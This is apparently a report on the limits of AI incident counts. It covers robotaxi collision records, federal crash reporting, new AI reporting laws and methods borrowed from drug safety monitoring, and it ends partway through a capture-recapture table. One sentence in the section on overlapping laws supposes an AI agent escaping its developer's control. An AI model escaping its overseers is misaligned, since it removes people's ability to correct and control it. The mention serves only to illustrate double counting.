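Cruise's car dragged the pedestrian on 2 October 2023, but the DMV's list has no Cruise collision with that date. California's best-known robotaxi accident therefore seems to be missing from the record that the study uses as its ground truth, possibly because of the permit rule.

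The comparison is good evidence that monthly changes in the AIID are a poor guide to monthly changes in Californian test collisions. It is much weaker evidence about yearly trends in serious accidents, which most users of the AIID care about more. A fairer test would check what share of each year's injury collisions in California, under either kind of permit, the AIID includes.

### Incidents per mile

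Companies reported 23.4 million autonomous test miles between December 2020 and November 2024, which made it possible to estimate an incident rate as well as a count. Over that period, the AIID's count of self-driving incidents was roughly flat, while its incidents per million miles fell by 0.023 a month. Abraham and colleagues conclude that growing deployment, rather than growing risk, accounts for the number of incidents.

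The fall is not statistically significant (p = 0.274). If the true rate had been constant, about 27% of samples would show a slope at least this steep. The average was 1.67 incidents per million miles, and the margin of error for the change over the four years runs from a fall of about three incidents per million miles to a rise of about one. The data are compatible with a large improvement, no change or a substantial worsening.

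The mileage also leaves out commercial driverless trips. According to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026), the annual reports cover testing permits, and companies needn't file them for operations under deployment permits. A paid robotaxi ride under a deployment permit therefore adds no miles to the exposure data, but if the car hits somebody, it can add an incident to the AIID. Test mileage roughly halved in the last year of the study, according to California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025). The drop fits badly with an explanation based on growing deployment, unless the growth was in the excluded commercial trips.

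Dividing the DMV's collisions by its test miles avoids most of this mismatch, because the rules for both apply to testing permits.

| Year to 30 November | Test miles | Collisions on the DMV's list | Collisions per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | over 9 million | about 143 | under 16 |
| 2024 | 4.5 million | about 88 | about 20 |
| 2025 | over 9 million | about 136 | about 15 |

These differences could be due to chance, so even the compulsory record shows no clear trend in the safety of test cars over three years.

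### Whether experts can rescue the news-based record

Abraham and colleagues argue that the AIID is still useful because a panel of experts could read its incidents, add what they know about the industry, and work out which phase a harm is in. To illustrate, they set aside the Tesla cases, because a human was supervising those cars, and concentrated on California. They assumed that companies rarely make their cars less safe, so that the number of miles driven determines how much harm occurs. Then they looked for incidents that revealed a change in deployment.

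They chose three events: a Waymo collision in February 2016, when the risk first appeared in California; a Cruise crash in June 2022, which they connect with faster deployment; and the Cruise dragging accident, after which the company left the market. In their view, these events mark two of the most important shifts in the DMV's record.

This account of the industry is plausible, but it doesn't test the method, because no panel met and the people doing the reasoning had already analysed the DMV data, so they knew which changes they were trying to find. The account also matches the DMV data only loosely. The nearest breakpoints are December 2021 and August 2023, and collisions on the DMV's list had already risen from 44 in 2020 to 117 in 2021, well before the Cruise crash of June 2022.

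The assumption that cars never become more dangerous is a more serious weakness. It rules out a rising harm rate, so only exposure can push up the number of accidents. But a government would want the panel to find out whether the harm rate is rising. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that their reasoning identifies changes in deployment, not in the underlying risk.

A real trial would give the news-based incidents to experts who haven't seen the compulsory data and ask them to estimate when the harm rate changed. Researchers could then compare those dates with the compulsory data. They would need to repeat the trial for several kinds of AI, because most harms, including the deepfakes that the same paper analyses, don't come from a few companies whose plans an expert can follow.

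### Crash reports to the federal government

Companies can file only what they know about, so compulsory records have reporting bias too. Since 2021, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, has required certain companies to report crashes involving vehicles with automated driving systems, which are meant to drive without supervision, or Level 2 systems, which steer and control speed while a human driver stays attentive. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, a crash can qualify if the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before it.

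Some cars automatically send data to their maker after a crash. With other cars, the maker may learn of a crash only if the owner gets in touch and mentions that the system was on. NHTSA warns that one company may report more crashes than another simply because its cars transmit more data. Suppose two carmakers each have 100 reportable crashes a year. One receives automatic data on 95 of them, and the other hears about 20 from customers. The first looks almost five times as dangerous. If the second then equips all its new cars with a data link, its count will rise for years as they replace the old ones, even if safety doesn't change.

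This problem mostly affects Level 2 systems, which are in millions of privately owned cars. The National Law Review reported that an early batch of data contained 392 Level 2 crashes from just 12 companies. Companies that run their own robotaxis generally learn of crashes quickly and in detail. Even for these companies, researchers can't calculate a harm rate from the federal data, because the order doesn't require companies to report how many vehicles they have or how far those vehicles drive.

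The rules also changed on 16 June 2025. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* lists what companies no longer have to report. A Level 2 crash no longer qualifies just because a vehicle needed towing. For automated driving systems, companies now have to report many minor crashes only if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000, although a company must still report a crash below that threshold if its vehicle struck something or was the only vehicle involved. If another car gently bumps a robotaxi from behind, the crash may therefore not appear in the data. When two companies know the same facts about a crash, only one needs to report it.

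These changes could have a large effect. NHTSA expects about 5,425 reportable crashes a year involving automated driving systems, 2,615 of them (48%) in the less serious category that the new rule narrowed. To compare 2024 with 2026, an analyst should use only crashes that qualified under both versions, such as those in which an airbag deployed or someone went to hospital. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department Keeps in Place Vital Car Crash Reporting Program* (2025) criticised the revision for not meaningfully addressing under-reporting by companies.

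### Human crashes that nobody reports

Under-reporting also complicates comparisons between self-driving cars and human drivers. Abraham and colleagues call their figure of 1.67 AIID incidents per million miles comparable to the US average of about 2.1 police-reported crashes, though they advise caution. The DMV's list implies about 21 collisions per million test miles for the same period. Self-driving cars look slightly safer than people or ten times as dangerous, depending on which record is used to count their crashes. Neither comparison is fair, because newspapers, the DMV and the police each record a different range of crashes.

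A robotaxi's sensors detect most minor collisions, but human drivers often don't report minor crashes to the police. US government researchers have estimated that the police never hear of about 60% of crashes that only damage property and about 32% of those that injure somebody. Waymo has used such estimates to scale up the human crash rate in its safety comparisons. For injury crashes, the factor is 1 ÷ (1 − 0.32), or about 1.47.

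This correction can change the result considerably. Suppose human drivers have two police-reported injury crashes per million miles and robotaxis have one, which is 50% fewer. The correction raises the human rate to 2.94, so robotaxis then have 66% fewer. Some correction is clearly right, since the company must report injuries that human drivers may not report. But the estimates are national averages, and robotaxis operate in a few cities where drivers may be more or less likely than average to call the police.

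The correction can also distort a trend. If a city's police stop attending minor crashes, the recorded human crash rate falls even though people drive no better. Deaths and airbag deployments are more reliable measures because police hear about a larger share of them, but they are rarer, so a company needs many more miles to show a difference.

### Reports on medical devices

Makers of medical devices in the United States must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have contributed to. Doctors and patients can report voluntarily.

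These reporting duties depend on somebody suspecting the device. When an infusion pump delivers ten times the right dose, a nurse can see that something is wrong with it. When software that reads chest scans misses a tumour, the radiologist may miss it too, and the diagnosis may come a year later at another hospital, where nobody has an obvious reason to file a report about the software. A missed tumour also isn't necessarily a malfunction, because every such program misses some.

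The FDA warns that its device reports alone can't show how often events happen or whether the rate is changing. For AI devices, a rise in reports might only mean that doctors have begun to suspect the software.

### What the new AI laws require

Governments have begun to create reporting duties for AI in general, which Mengesha and colleagues describe as narrow and fragmented. Companies have 15 days to report an incident under California's SB 53 and 72 hours under New York's law (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026).

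| Law | Who must report | What they must report | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" | Serious incidents, to the EU's AI Office | August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers and deployers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or credit | Serious incidents, to national authorities | Originally August 2026 |
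| California, SB 53 | A handful of frontier AI developers | Catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | A handful of frontier AI developers | Much the same as in California | 1 January 2027 |

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, until December 2027 in some cases and August 2028 in others, which may affect when reporting under Article 73 begins. An analyst should check which date applies to the systems in question before interpreting a low count.

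Since 2023, China has required generative AI providers to report illegal content to the government, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. But illegal content is not the same as harm, and a count of it would depend heavily on what the government had banned.

Little of this information will become public. Mengesha and colleagues note that the EU has no requirement to combine or share the reports, and that neither state law requires public disclosure. California's law does direct the state's emergency services office to write an annual anonymized summary of the incidents, starting in 2027. A yearly total without details would still be useful, but nobody outside the government could check it for duplicates or changes in definition.

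The laws also leave out most of the harms in the news-based collections. A voice-cloning scam against a pensioner is neither a catastrophe nor a loss of control, so the American laws don't cover it. The EU's definition of a serious incident excludes many harms that Mengesha and colleagues think most people would consider serious. Researchers who study fraud and harassment will still depend on news and surveys.

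The duties also fall mainly on the companies that make or use the systems, and these companies may not know about the harm. Other industries collect reports from more people. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* discusses a study of collisions between aircraft and wildlife, which estimated that 91% were reported to the US aviation regulator. One central system supplied most of the reports, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added details to another 7%.

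### How a new duty raises the count

A new reporting duty increases the number of known incidents even if harm stays the same. Suppose frontier AI models cause 100 serious incidents every year, and a regulator learns of 10 from the news. A law then requires companies to report incidents. They file 40 reports in the first year and 70 in the second, as their engineers and lawyers work out what qualifies. The regulator's count has risen sevenfold in two years with no change in harm. Leaving out the year the law took effect doesn't solve the problem, because the increase from 40 to 70 also comes from changes in reporting.

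Stronger enforcement can also increase the number of reports later on. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the European Commission had gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models, a year after their reporting duty began. If reports under Article 55 increase from that month, fear of fines is one likely reason.

Overlapping laws can also inflate a combined total. If an AI agent escapes its developer's control, the developer might have to report the incident to the EU, California and New York. Anyone adding up the three governments' figures would count one event three times. NHTSA handles this by giving reports about the same crash a shared identifier, but the AI laws have no common identifier across jurisdictions.

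The laws will affect public collections less directly, because most of the reports will stay confidential. They could still raise the AIID's count, for instance if companies publish incidents they have to report anyway. They could also lower it, if companies tell the regulator and then feel no need to tell anyone else.

California's rules for reporting self-driving collisions changed on 28 April 2026, as set out in the California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026). Companies with deployment permits must now report their collisions too, which will raise the count by adding those from commercial robotaxi rides. But the state also adopted the federal criteria of June 2025, under which some minor collisions no longer qualify, and this will lower the count. The DMV series therefore combines two different records if it is extended past April 2026, and we can't tell from the change in the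 count at that point whether the cars became safer.

The safest approach is to treat the new record as a separate series. An analyst who needs a longer series can keep only the collisions that both sets of rules cover, such as those in which a car on a testing permit injured somebody. A regulator can help by having companies file under both sets of rules for a year, which would show how much of the jump comes from the change in rules.

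The new rules also fix the biggest gap in the mileage data by requiring companies to report all miles driven under deployment permits, including those driven by privately owned cars. By the second half of 2028, California should have two full years of commercial miles and collisions reported under the same rules, enough to compare its robotaxis' collision rates between the two years.

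## How drug safety monitoring handles voluntary reports

Clinical trials are too small and too short to reveal every side effect of a new medicine, so drug regulators also collect reports from people who suspect that a medicine has harmed somebody. These reports share most of the weaknesses of AI incident collections. Few harms are reported, publicity can cause a surge in reports, and a single report rarely proves what caused the harm. Regulators have worked with such data for more than half a century, and they use it mainly to notice possible problems. They use other sources to find out how common a problem is or whether it is growing.

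### How many side effects go unreported

An American doctor or patient can report a suspected side effect to the FDA or to the manufacturer, which must forward the report to the agency. CU Anschutz's research guide *FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS)* explains that nobody has to prove the drug caused the event, and that the same case may arrive twice, once from the patient and once from the company. The FDA handled about 6 million reports a year on drugs, vaccines, medical devices and other products in seven separate databases, which it began merging in 2026.

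Most side effects are never reported to a regulator. Researchers can measure the gap by monitoring patients closely in a hospital or general practice, counting the reactions, and checking how many were reported. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 such studies from 12 countries. In the median study, 94% of reactions went unreported, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%.

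That range is too wide for estimating the number of real cases from the number of reports. If a regulator has 100 reports, the median implies about 1,700 real cases, but the ends of the range imply about 560 and 5,000.

Doctors don't reliably report serious reactions either. In five general-practice studies, the median under-reporting was 95% for all reactions and 80% for the more serious ones, but in five hospital studies it was 95% even for serious reactions. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* notes that over six years, Canada's national programme received reports on only 4% of 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a severe skin reaction that can be fatal. It also describes an Australian centre where staff reported 72% of severe skin reactions to drugs. A multiplier from one hospital can therefore be badly wrong for another, even for similar reactions.

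Two later reviews cover the reasons people don't report reactions, but neither gives a new estimate of how many go unreported. García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals*, updated an earlier review that had found a strong link between under-reporting and professionals' knowledge and attitudes. Costa, Abeijon and colleagues (2023), in *Factors associated with underreporting of adverse drug reactions by patients*, studied the same issue among patients. Knowledge and attitudes can change, and reporting rates may change with them. If the number of reactions stays the same and doctors go from reporting 6% of them to 9%, under-reporting falls only from 94% to 91%, but the number of reports rises by half.

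### The Weber effect

In 1984, J.C.P. Weber described how British reports of side effects from a group of painkillers rose until about the end of the second year after approval and then fell. Other researchers came to expect this pattern, now called the Weber effect, with every new drug. If AI products followed it, a chatbot would seem to become safer in its third year because people had become less likely to report its faults.

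The evidence for a general Weber effect is weak. In *The Weber Effect*, Hoffman, Dimbil and colleagues (2014) examined 334,984 US reports on 62 drugs approved between 2006 and 2010. Reports typically rose for about three quarters and then stayed fairly level. Of the 42 drugs with enough data to test for a decline after the second year, six showed a significant decline and 14 showed a significant rise.

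Four of the five authors worked for AdverseEvents, a firm that analyses such reports, and they had no figures on how many patients took each drug. The missing figures matter more, because a steady number of reports can hide a Weber effect if the number of patients is growing. However, Hoffman and colleagues cite another study that adjusted for use and didn't find the effect either.

Local rules may explain some of the disagreement. When Weber was writing, British guidelines told doctors to watch new drugs especially closely for two years. Under Japan's more intensive scheme, company representatives visit prescribers every two to four weeks in the first six months after a launch, according to *Bias in Spontaneous Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Japan*. Reporting patterns also differ between drugs under the same rules. *Diverging Safety Signals* compares EU reports on three treatments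 for spinal muscular atrophy, a muscle-wasting disease, and finds the Weber pattern for only one.

An early peak can also be real. Researchers in Japan had data on all patients who took the drug iguratimod, so their figures depended much less on who chose to report. Side effects were still most frequent just after the launch. *Effectiveness of drug safety measures* attributes the later fall partly to warnings and other measures by the manufacturer. Doctors may have caught some of the early cases because they were watching more closely, but treating the whole decline as reporting bias would have hidden a real improvement.

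So there is no standard curve to subtract from reports on a new AI model. But Weber found that the decline came from mild reactions, while reports of serious ones, such as perforated ulcers, stayed fairly constant from year to year. This suggests a useful check: if total reports on a chatbot fall but reported deaths do not, fading interest is a better explanation than a safer product.

### Warnings, publicity and lawsuits

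Drug researchers call it "stimulated reporting" when a warning, a news story or a lawsuit draws people's attention to a side effect and prompts them to report it. In France, reports of rhabdomyolysis, a breakdown of muscle tissue, more than doubled after the problem received attention in 2001, according to *Adverse Drug Reactions, Power, Harm Reduction, Regulation and the ADRe Profiles*. The manufacturer withdrew cerivastatin, a cholesterol-lowering drug known as a statin, that year. Reports on other statins also rose, which researchers call a ripple effect.

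Hoffman, Demakas and colleagues (2014) argue in *Stimulated Reporting* that cases in which a safety alert prompts more reports are exceptions. They compared reports before and after FDA alerts. As a control, they made the same comparison around an imaginary alert five quarters earlier for each drug that had enough data. Over the longer of their two time frames, reports rose by at least half after 12 of 43 real alerts and 12 of 43 imaginary ones. Reports of the side effects named in the alerts rose that much after 17 of 61 real alerts and 33 of 61 imaginary ones.

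The control is flawed because the year after the imaginary alert is also the year before the real one, when the reports that prompted the FDA to act may have been piling up. If so, reports would rise after the imaginary alert, and the real alert would start from a high level. The comparison shows that alerts don't usually add a further jump, but it can't rule out an effect of publicity, especially if newspapers were writing about the side effect before the real alert.

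Hoffman and colleagues also list earlier studies of particular drugs that did find stimulated reporting, including an Italian study in which three of four official warnings increased reporting. A study of statins from 1998 to 2004 is the most relevant to AI. After FDA warnings, reports of the side effects in question increased but reports of the same drugs' other side effects did not, because publicity had made people more alert to a particular combination of drug and side effect.

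Legal advertising is another possible cause, since American law firms advertise for people who believe a drug has injured them. *Does Attorney Advertising Stimulate Adverse Event Reporting* (2020) examined 412,901 reports from one year on 28 groups of drugs featured in such advertisements. According to Schachtman Law's *Lawsuit Industry Advertising Indirectly Stimulates Adverse Event Reporting*, the study found that the number of reports was associated with FDA safety actions and Google searches, but not with the amount of advertising. The association with Google searches is ambiguous, because people also search for a side effect when they have it.

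Lawsuits may still affect voluntary reporting even where advertisements don't. *FDA Officials Explain When Litigation Can Impact Drug Safety Signals* (Brennan, 2019) describes a letter in which two FDA officials wrote that reports connected with litigation can affect the search for side effects. AI incident collections are at least as exposed to this problem, because a private death often becomes a news story through a court complaint against a chatbot company.

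### The disproportionality ratio

Because regulators don't know what share of cases people report, they often compare reports with other reports. A disproportionality ratio shows whether one kind of harm makes up a larger share of the reports on one product than of the reports on others. Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues (2024), in *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, set out the usual calculation, which starts from a table with two rows and two columns. Here is an invented example for chatbots:

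| | Self-harm reports | Other reports | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product A | a = 40 | b = 160 | 200 |
| Other products | c = 50 | d = 950 | 1,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio divides the share of self-harm among A's reports by the share among everyone else's:

**proportional reporting ratio = [a ÷ (a + b)] ÷ [c ÷ (c + d)]**

That gives a ratio of 20% ÷ 5% = 4, with a margin of error from about 2.7 to 5.9. Product A easily meets a common standard for a closer look, which is a ratio of at least 2, at least three reports, and a statistical test showing that chance is an unlikely explanation.

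The next table shows how the ratio responds to changes in reporting or in the products.

| What changes | Self-harm share, A | Self-harm share, others | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 of 200 | 50 of 1,000 | 4.0 |
| Publicity doubles all reports on A | 80 of 400 | 50 of 1,000 | 4.0 |
| Publicity doubles only A's self-harm reports | 80 of 240 | 50 of 1,000 | 6.7 |
| Publicity doubles self-harm reports on every product | 80 of 240 | 100 of 1,050 | 3.5 |
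| A's maker halves its other harms | 40 of 120 | 50 of 1,000 | 6.7 |
| Product B gets 200 extra self-harm reports | 40 of 200 | 250 of 1,200 | 0.96 |

A company's general fame cancels out of the ratio. If people are twice as likely to report anything that goes wrong with A, both of A's columns double and the ratio stays at 4, whereas a raw count would double.

The ratio doesn't correct for publicity about one harm from one product. If newspapers write about A and suicide, and only reports of suicide with A double, the ratio rises to 6.7 although A is no more dangerous than before. The statin study found this kind of selective increase, and much of the recent coverage of chatbots probably produces it too. *Real-world pharmacovigilance analysis of adverse events*, a study of antidepressants in children and adolescents, warns of the same problem in reports of suicidality.

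If general publicity about chatbots and self-harm doubles self-harm reports for every product, the proportional ratio in the example falls slightly, from 4 to 3.5. The reporting odds ratio, a closely related measure calculated as (a ÷ b) ÷ (c ÷ d), stays at 4.75. An analyst who uses the odds ratio can therefore ignore how famous the company is and how topical the harm is, as long as the two affect reporting independently. Extra attention to a particular combination of company and harm still biases the odds ratio, and the formula can't separate that bias from a real difference between products.

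The last row of the table shows masking. Product B has had so much publicity that self-harm now makes up 21% of the reports on A's competitors, so A looks normal. Cutroneo and colleagues advise analysts who suspect masking to remove the dominant product's reports and recalculate the ratio, which here brings it back to 4.

A more basic limitation for measuring trends is that the ratio cancels out a general increase in harm as well as a general increase in publicity. If either publicity or every kind of harm from A doubles, A's self-harm reports go from 40 of 200 to 80 of 400, and the ratio stays at 4. The ratio can even rise because a product has improved. If A's maker halves the product's other harms and leaves self-harm unchanged, the ratio rises to 6.7.

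Cutroneo and colleagues suggest calculating the ratio for each period to see whether it changed after a burst of publicity. Event dates, which the AIID records, make this check more informative. If reports jump after a famous lawsuit but most of the new ones concern older events, the lawsuit probably prompted them.

### From a signal to a measured risk

A high ratio is at most a signal, meaning information that justifies further investigation. Regulators don't treat it as a risk. They also don't calculate incidence rates (how often a side effect occurs among the people who take a drug) from the number of reports, because reports don't show what share of cases people report, how many patients took the drug, or how many of the reported events the drug caused.

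Researchers often ignore the limits of disproportionality ratios. Cutroneo and colleagues cite a check of 100 randomly selected disproportionality studies, which found that many overstated the evidence of cause, handled biases poorly or used the ratios to compare the safety of drugs. Other researchers compared the ratios with risks measured in proper studies and found only a weak to moderate correlation.

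Regulators can follow up a signal by comparing the observed number of cases with the number expected if the product had no effect. The expected number is the background rate multiplied by the number of people exposed and how long they were exposed. Suppose 1.2 in 1,000 people harm themselves in a year and a million people use a product for a year. About 1,200 users would harm themselves even if the product were harmless. A regulator that receives 300 reports has learned almost nothing, because most cases go unreported. If it receives 2,000, under-reporting can't explain the excess, but duplicate reports could, or the product may attract people already at higher risk.

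Controls help distinguish a rise in harm from a rise in reporting. A control product is one that similar people use for a similar purpose. A control outcome is a harm the product is unlikely to cause, such as broken bones among chatbot users. If reports of broken bones rise as fast as reports of self-harm, people are probably just reporting more.

Active monitoring does not need reports. The FDA's Sentinel system searches insurance and other health records for people who started a drug and later received a particular diagnosis. It finds a case even if neither the patient nor the doctor suspected the drug, provided the patient sought treatment.

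In July 2023, reports of suicidal thoughts among patients taking semaglutide and liraglutide, drugs for diabetes and weight loss, led European and American regulators to investigate. *Disproportionality Analysis From World Health Organization Data on Semaglutide, Liraglutide, and Suicidality* (Schoretsanitis, Weiler and colleagues, 2024) then searched a worldwide database of more than 36 million reports. Of 30,527 reports on semaglutide, 94 mentioned suicidal thoughts. The reporting odds ratio was 1.45, with a margin of error from 1.18 to 1.77, and the paper called for urgent clarification.

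Their other results were less consistent. The ratio was 5.56 when they compared semaglutide with dapagliflozin, another diabetes drug, and 3.86 with metformin. But reports of suicide attempts on semaglutide were unusually rare, with a ratio of 0.16 against all other drugs. Excluding patients who also took antidepressants lowered the ratio for suicidal thoughts to 1.28, which was no longer a signal by one of the study's two measures.

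Other databases gave different results. *Glucagon-like Peptide-1 Receptor Agonists and Suicidal Ideation* found that suicidal events in European reports were more strongly associated with liraglutide than with semaglutide, although the worldwide data had shown no signal for liraglutide. *Comparative pharmacovigilance analysis of suicidality-related adverse events* found no signal for semaglutide in American reports.

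The regulators settled the question with other kinds of data. The FDA (2026) pooled 91 placebo-controlled trials of these drugs, with 107,910 patients, and found no increase in suicidal thoughts or behaviour. It also used Sentinel to follow 2,243,138 people with diabetes who had started either one of these drugs or one from a control class. According to the Sentinel Initiative's *Glucagon-Like Peptide-1 Receptor Agonists & Intentional Self-Harm*, there were 1.13 cases of self-harm per 1,000 patients per year with the suspected drugs and 1.22 with the control class. After adjustment, the risk with the suspected drugs was 0.93 times the risk with the control class, with a margin of error from 0.81 to 1.08. In January 2026, the FDA asked manufacturers to remove the warning about suicidal thoughts and behaviour from the weight-loss versions.

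Sentinel data alone couldn't have refuted the signal. The reports were mostly about suicidal thoughts, which often don't appear in insurance records, and many came from people who wanted to lose weight, while the main comparison covered people with diabetes. The trials provided the missing evidence on suicidal thoughts and on people trying to lose weight.

Active monitoring can also give a wrong answer. In *Dabigatran and Postmarketing Reports of Bleeding*, three FDA officials, Ross Southworth, Reichman and Unger (2013), discuss a blood thinner approved in 2010. It drew many reports of serious bleeding, more than warfarin, which had been the standard treatment for nearly 60 years. Doctors already knew that warfarin causes bleeding, so they had less reason to report it. An early version of Sentinel seemed to confirm this explanation. NHS's *A Comparison of Results* gives rates of stomach and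 gut bleeding of 1.6 per 100,000 days with dabigatran and 3.5 with warfarin. *FDA Officials Calm Concerns Over Excessive Bleeding with Dabigatran* (Husten, 2013) recounts that the three officials called the reports "a salient example of stimulated reporting".

A year later, the FDA (2014) published a study of more than 134,000 older patients that could better adjust for differences between the two groups. Major bleeding in the stomach and gut was 28% more common with dabigatran than with warfarin, while bleeding in the brain was 66% less common. Publicity may well have inflated the reports, but part of the signal was real, and the first study had missed it. The FDA thought the patients' ages might explain the difference between the two studies.

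Publicity can also affect health records. *Adverse Drug Reactions, Power, Harm Reduction, Regulation and the ADRe Profiles* reports that the share of adults with a mental health appointment each month rose from 8.32% to 8.93% after warnings that certain asthma and allergy drugs could affect mood. This was apparently because patients and doctors had become more alert. Records of hospital admissions are less prone to this problem than records of appointments, since fewer people are admitted just because they read the news.

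### What carries over to AI

The formulas transfer to AI without difficulty. The conditions that make them useful in medicine are harder to reproduce.

Drug safety monitoring depends on knowing which product a report is about. A tablet with a given name and dose contains the same substance for years, but a company can replace the model behind a chatbot without renaming it, so reports from January and June may concern different systems. Worth and colleagues couldn't identify the underlying model for most of the AIID incidents they tried to trace. A chatbot company could fix this for its own product by attaching the model version to every complaint made through the app, but no comparable fix exists for cloned voices and fake images.

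Usage data is also much better for drugs than for AI. The FDA reported that American pharmacies had dispensed about 6.2 million dabigatran prescriptions to 934,000 patients by the end of 2013. When researchers in Japan lacked patient numbers, they used the quantity of each drug that companies had shipped. AI companies choose when to publish user numbers, and a count of weekly users doesn't distinguish someone who asked for one recipe from someone who talked to a chatbot every night.

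The easiest part to copy would be the duty on drug companies to forward what doctors and patients tell them. The new AI laws mostly require reports of a narrow range of serious incidents. A general duty to forward complaints would produce far more data, but the number of reports would still depend on the reporting rules. In Germany, reports on ADHD drugs grew between 2017 and 2018, which *Prescribing trends and spontaneous reporting patterns of adverse drug reactions* attributes mainly to a European law that made companies forward non-serious reports as well. The same study suggests that a fall in 2022 may have happened because people were busy reporting reactions to covid vaccines.

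Medicine also has trained reporters. Doctors see patients before and after treatment, keep notes, and know which side effects to look for. Even so, Hazell and Shakir's figures show that many side effects go unreported. Many drug reports also come from the public. Consumers sent 49% of the suicidality reports on semaglutide that Schoretsanitis and colleagues analysed. No profession observes AI users as closely as doctors observe patients, but fraud teams at banks, emergency doctors, school counsellors and judges regularly see particular harms. A fixed panel of such people, all asked the same questions every month, would give a steadier series than an open form, because a news story couldn't change who was on the panel, although it could still change what they noticed.

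To decide whether a drug caused a reaction, doctors consider the timing, the dose, and whether the problem went away when the patient stopped the drug. Suicidal thoughts stopped in 62.5% of the semaglutide and liraglutide cases after patients came off the drug, yet the later studies found no increased risk. Chatbot cases often include a transcript of what the product told the user, which is better evidence. If the company has kept the old model, investigators can run the same conversation many times to see how often it gives a dangerous reply. Even if the transcript proves that a reply was harmful, investigators can't use it to prove that the person would have been safe without that reply.

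Voluntary reports therefore suit some AI harms better than others. According to Cutroneo and colleagues, they work best for rare events that drugs are known to cause, such as certain dangerous heart rhythms, and poorly for common ones such as heart attacks, which health records track better. By the same reasoning, reports can quickly reveal a new problem with fabricated court citations, because these were rare before chatbots. They are a poor guide to self-harm, which was already common.

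Disproportionality ratios also depend on the comparison group. The AIID has enough records to calculate them, but it covers cars, cameras and deepfakes as well as chatbots, so almost any chatbot would show an excess of self-harm reports compared with the whole database. A useful analysis would compare chatbots only with one another, which at present leaves very few cases for each company.

### Proposals for AI

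Several recent papers recommend a system of this kind for AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) proposes that developers and users of AI models report problems that appear after release. It cites the American reporting systems for drugs, vaccines, aircraft, cars and computer security as precedents, and predicts that the reports will reduce the gap between what companies know and what the government knows. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) proposes combining reports from individuals to evaluate AI systems already in use.

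These are sensible ways to discover unknown problems, which is what drug reports are good for. But when Mengesha and colleagues interviewed people who work on AI safety in governments, companies, universities and civil society, they consistently heard that people needed to know which harms are becoming more frequent or more severe. Drug regulators don't try to answer that question from voluntary reports, even though they receive millions of them a year.

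Abraham and colleagues go further and propose that counts influence enforcement. They suggest that regulators sort the incident reports they receive under the EU's AI Act into phases like those of an epidemic, and respond with audits or closer supervision when a harm moves from rare emergence to rapid expansion. They also suggest that California could tighten its reporting requirements when a type of incident crosses a set threshold.

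Stimulated reporting is a serious problem for this plan. A famous lawsuit could push a harm into "rapid expansion" by prompting people to report old cases. If this led to a demand for more reports, the count would rise again and seem to justify the decision. Abraham and colleagues accept that accurate monitoring depends on better information about exposure and more detailed dates. A reporting form could collect some of this by asking when the event happened, which version of the product was involved, and whether the person had recently heard of a similar case. Before tightening any rules, a regulator could then check whether an apparent surge remained after excluding old events and reports that followed a news story.

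## Estimating unrecorded incidents from the overlap between collections

Drug regulators can't tell from their reports how many cases went unreported. Capture-recapture is a method for estimating such a number from the overlap between two or more incomplete lists. *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting* (Doerfler, Mao and colleagues, 2025) traces it to ecologists counting wild animals. An ecologist nets some fish, marks them and puts them back, then nets the lake again. If 40% of the second catch is marked, the first catch was probably about 40% of all the fish.

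### The two-list formula

With incident collections, each list plays the part of a catch, and an incident on both lists is a marked fish. If the lists hold n₁ and n₂ incidents and share m, the estimated total is:

**N = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m**

Suppose one collection holds 200 incidents from a given year, another holds 150, and 60 are on both. The first collection has 60 of the second's 150, or 40%. If it also has 40% of all incidents, there were 200 ÷ 0.4 = 500. Together the collections hold 290 different incidents, so both missed the other 210. The standard margin of error runs from about 417 to 576, but it covers only chance. The estimate also depends on four assumptions:

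- **A closed population.** Both lists draw on the same set of events, such as those in one country in one year.
- **Correct matching.** Researchers can tell which entries on the two lists describe the same event.
- **Independence.** Being on one list makes an event neither more nor less likely to be on the other.
- **Equal chances.** Every event is equally likely to get onto a list. It is enough if this holds for one of the two.

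The independence assumption matters most for AI incidents. In the example, 60 of the incidents on the second list are also on the first and 90 are not, so the odds of being on the first list are 2 to 3. The formula assumes the same odds for incidents that are not on the second list. The first list has 140 of those, so the formula implies that another 210 are on neither list, for a total of 500. Suppose instead that being on the second list triples the odds of being on the first, perhaps because contributors to one collection read the other. The odds for incidents not on the second list are then 2 to 9, so 630 are on neither list and the true total is 920. The two lists are the same in both cases, so no analysis of them can show which total is right.

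Even if neither list copies from the other, the estimate will also be too low when some events are more likely to be recorded than others. Suppose there are 100 dramatic events, each with a 90% chance of appearing on each list, and 900 quiet ones, each with a 10% chance. Each list holds 90 dramatic and 90 quiet events. The lists share 81 dramatic events and nine quiet ones, so the estimate is 180 × 180 ÷ 90 = 360, although there were 1,000 events.

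### Why the estimate can move when harm does not

If copying between the lists and the chances of recording stay the same from year to year, the estimate is too low by the same proportion each year, and the trend is unaffected. Changes in the lists can distort the trend. The events are the same in every row of the table below.

| What changes | First list | Second list | Shared | Estimated total |
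|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 200 | 150 | 60 | 500 |
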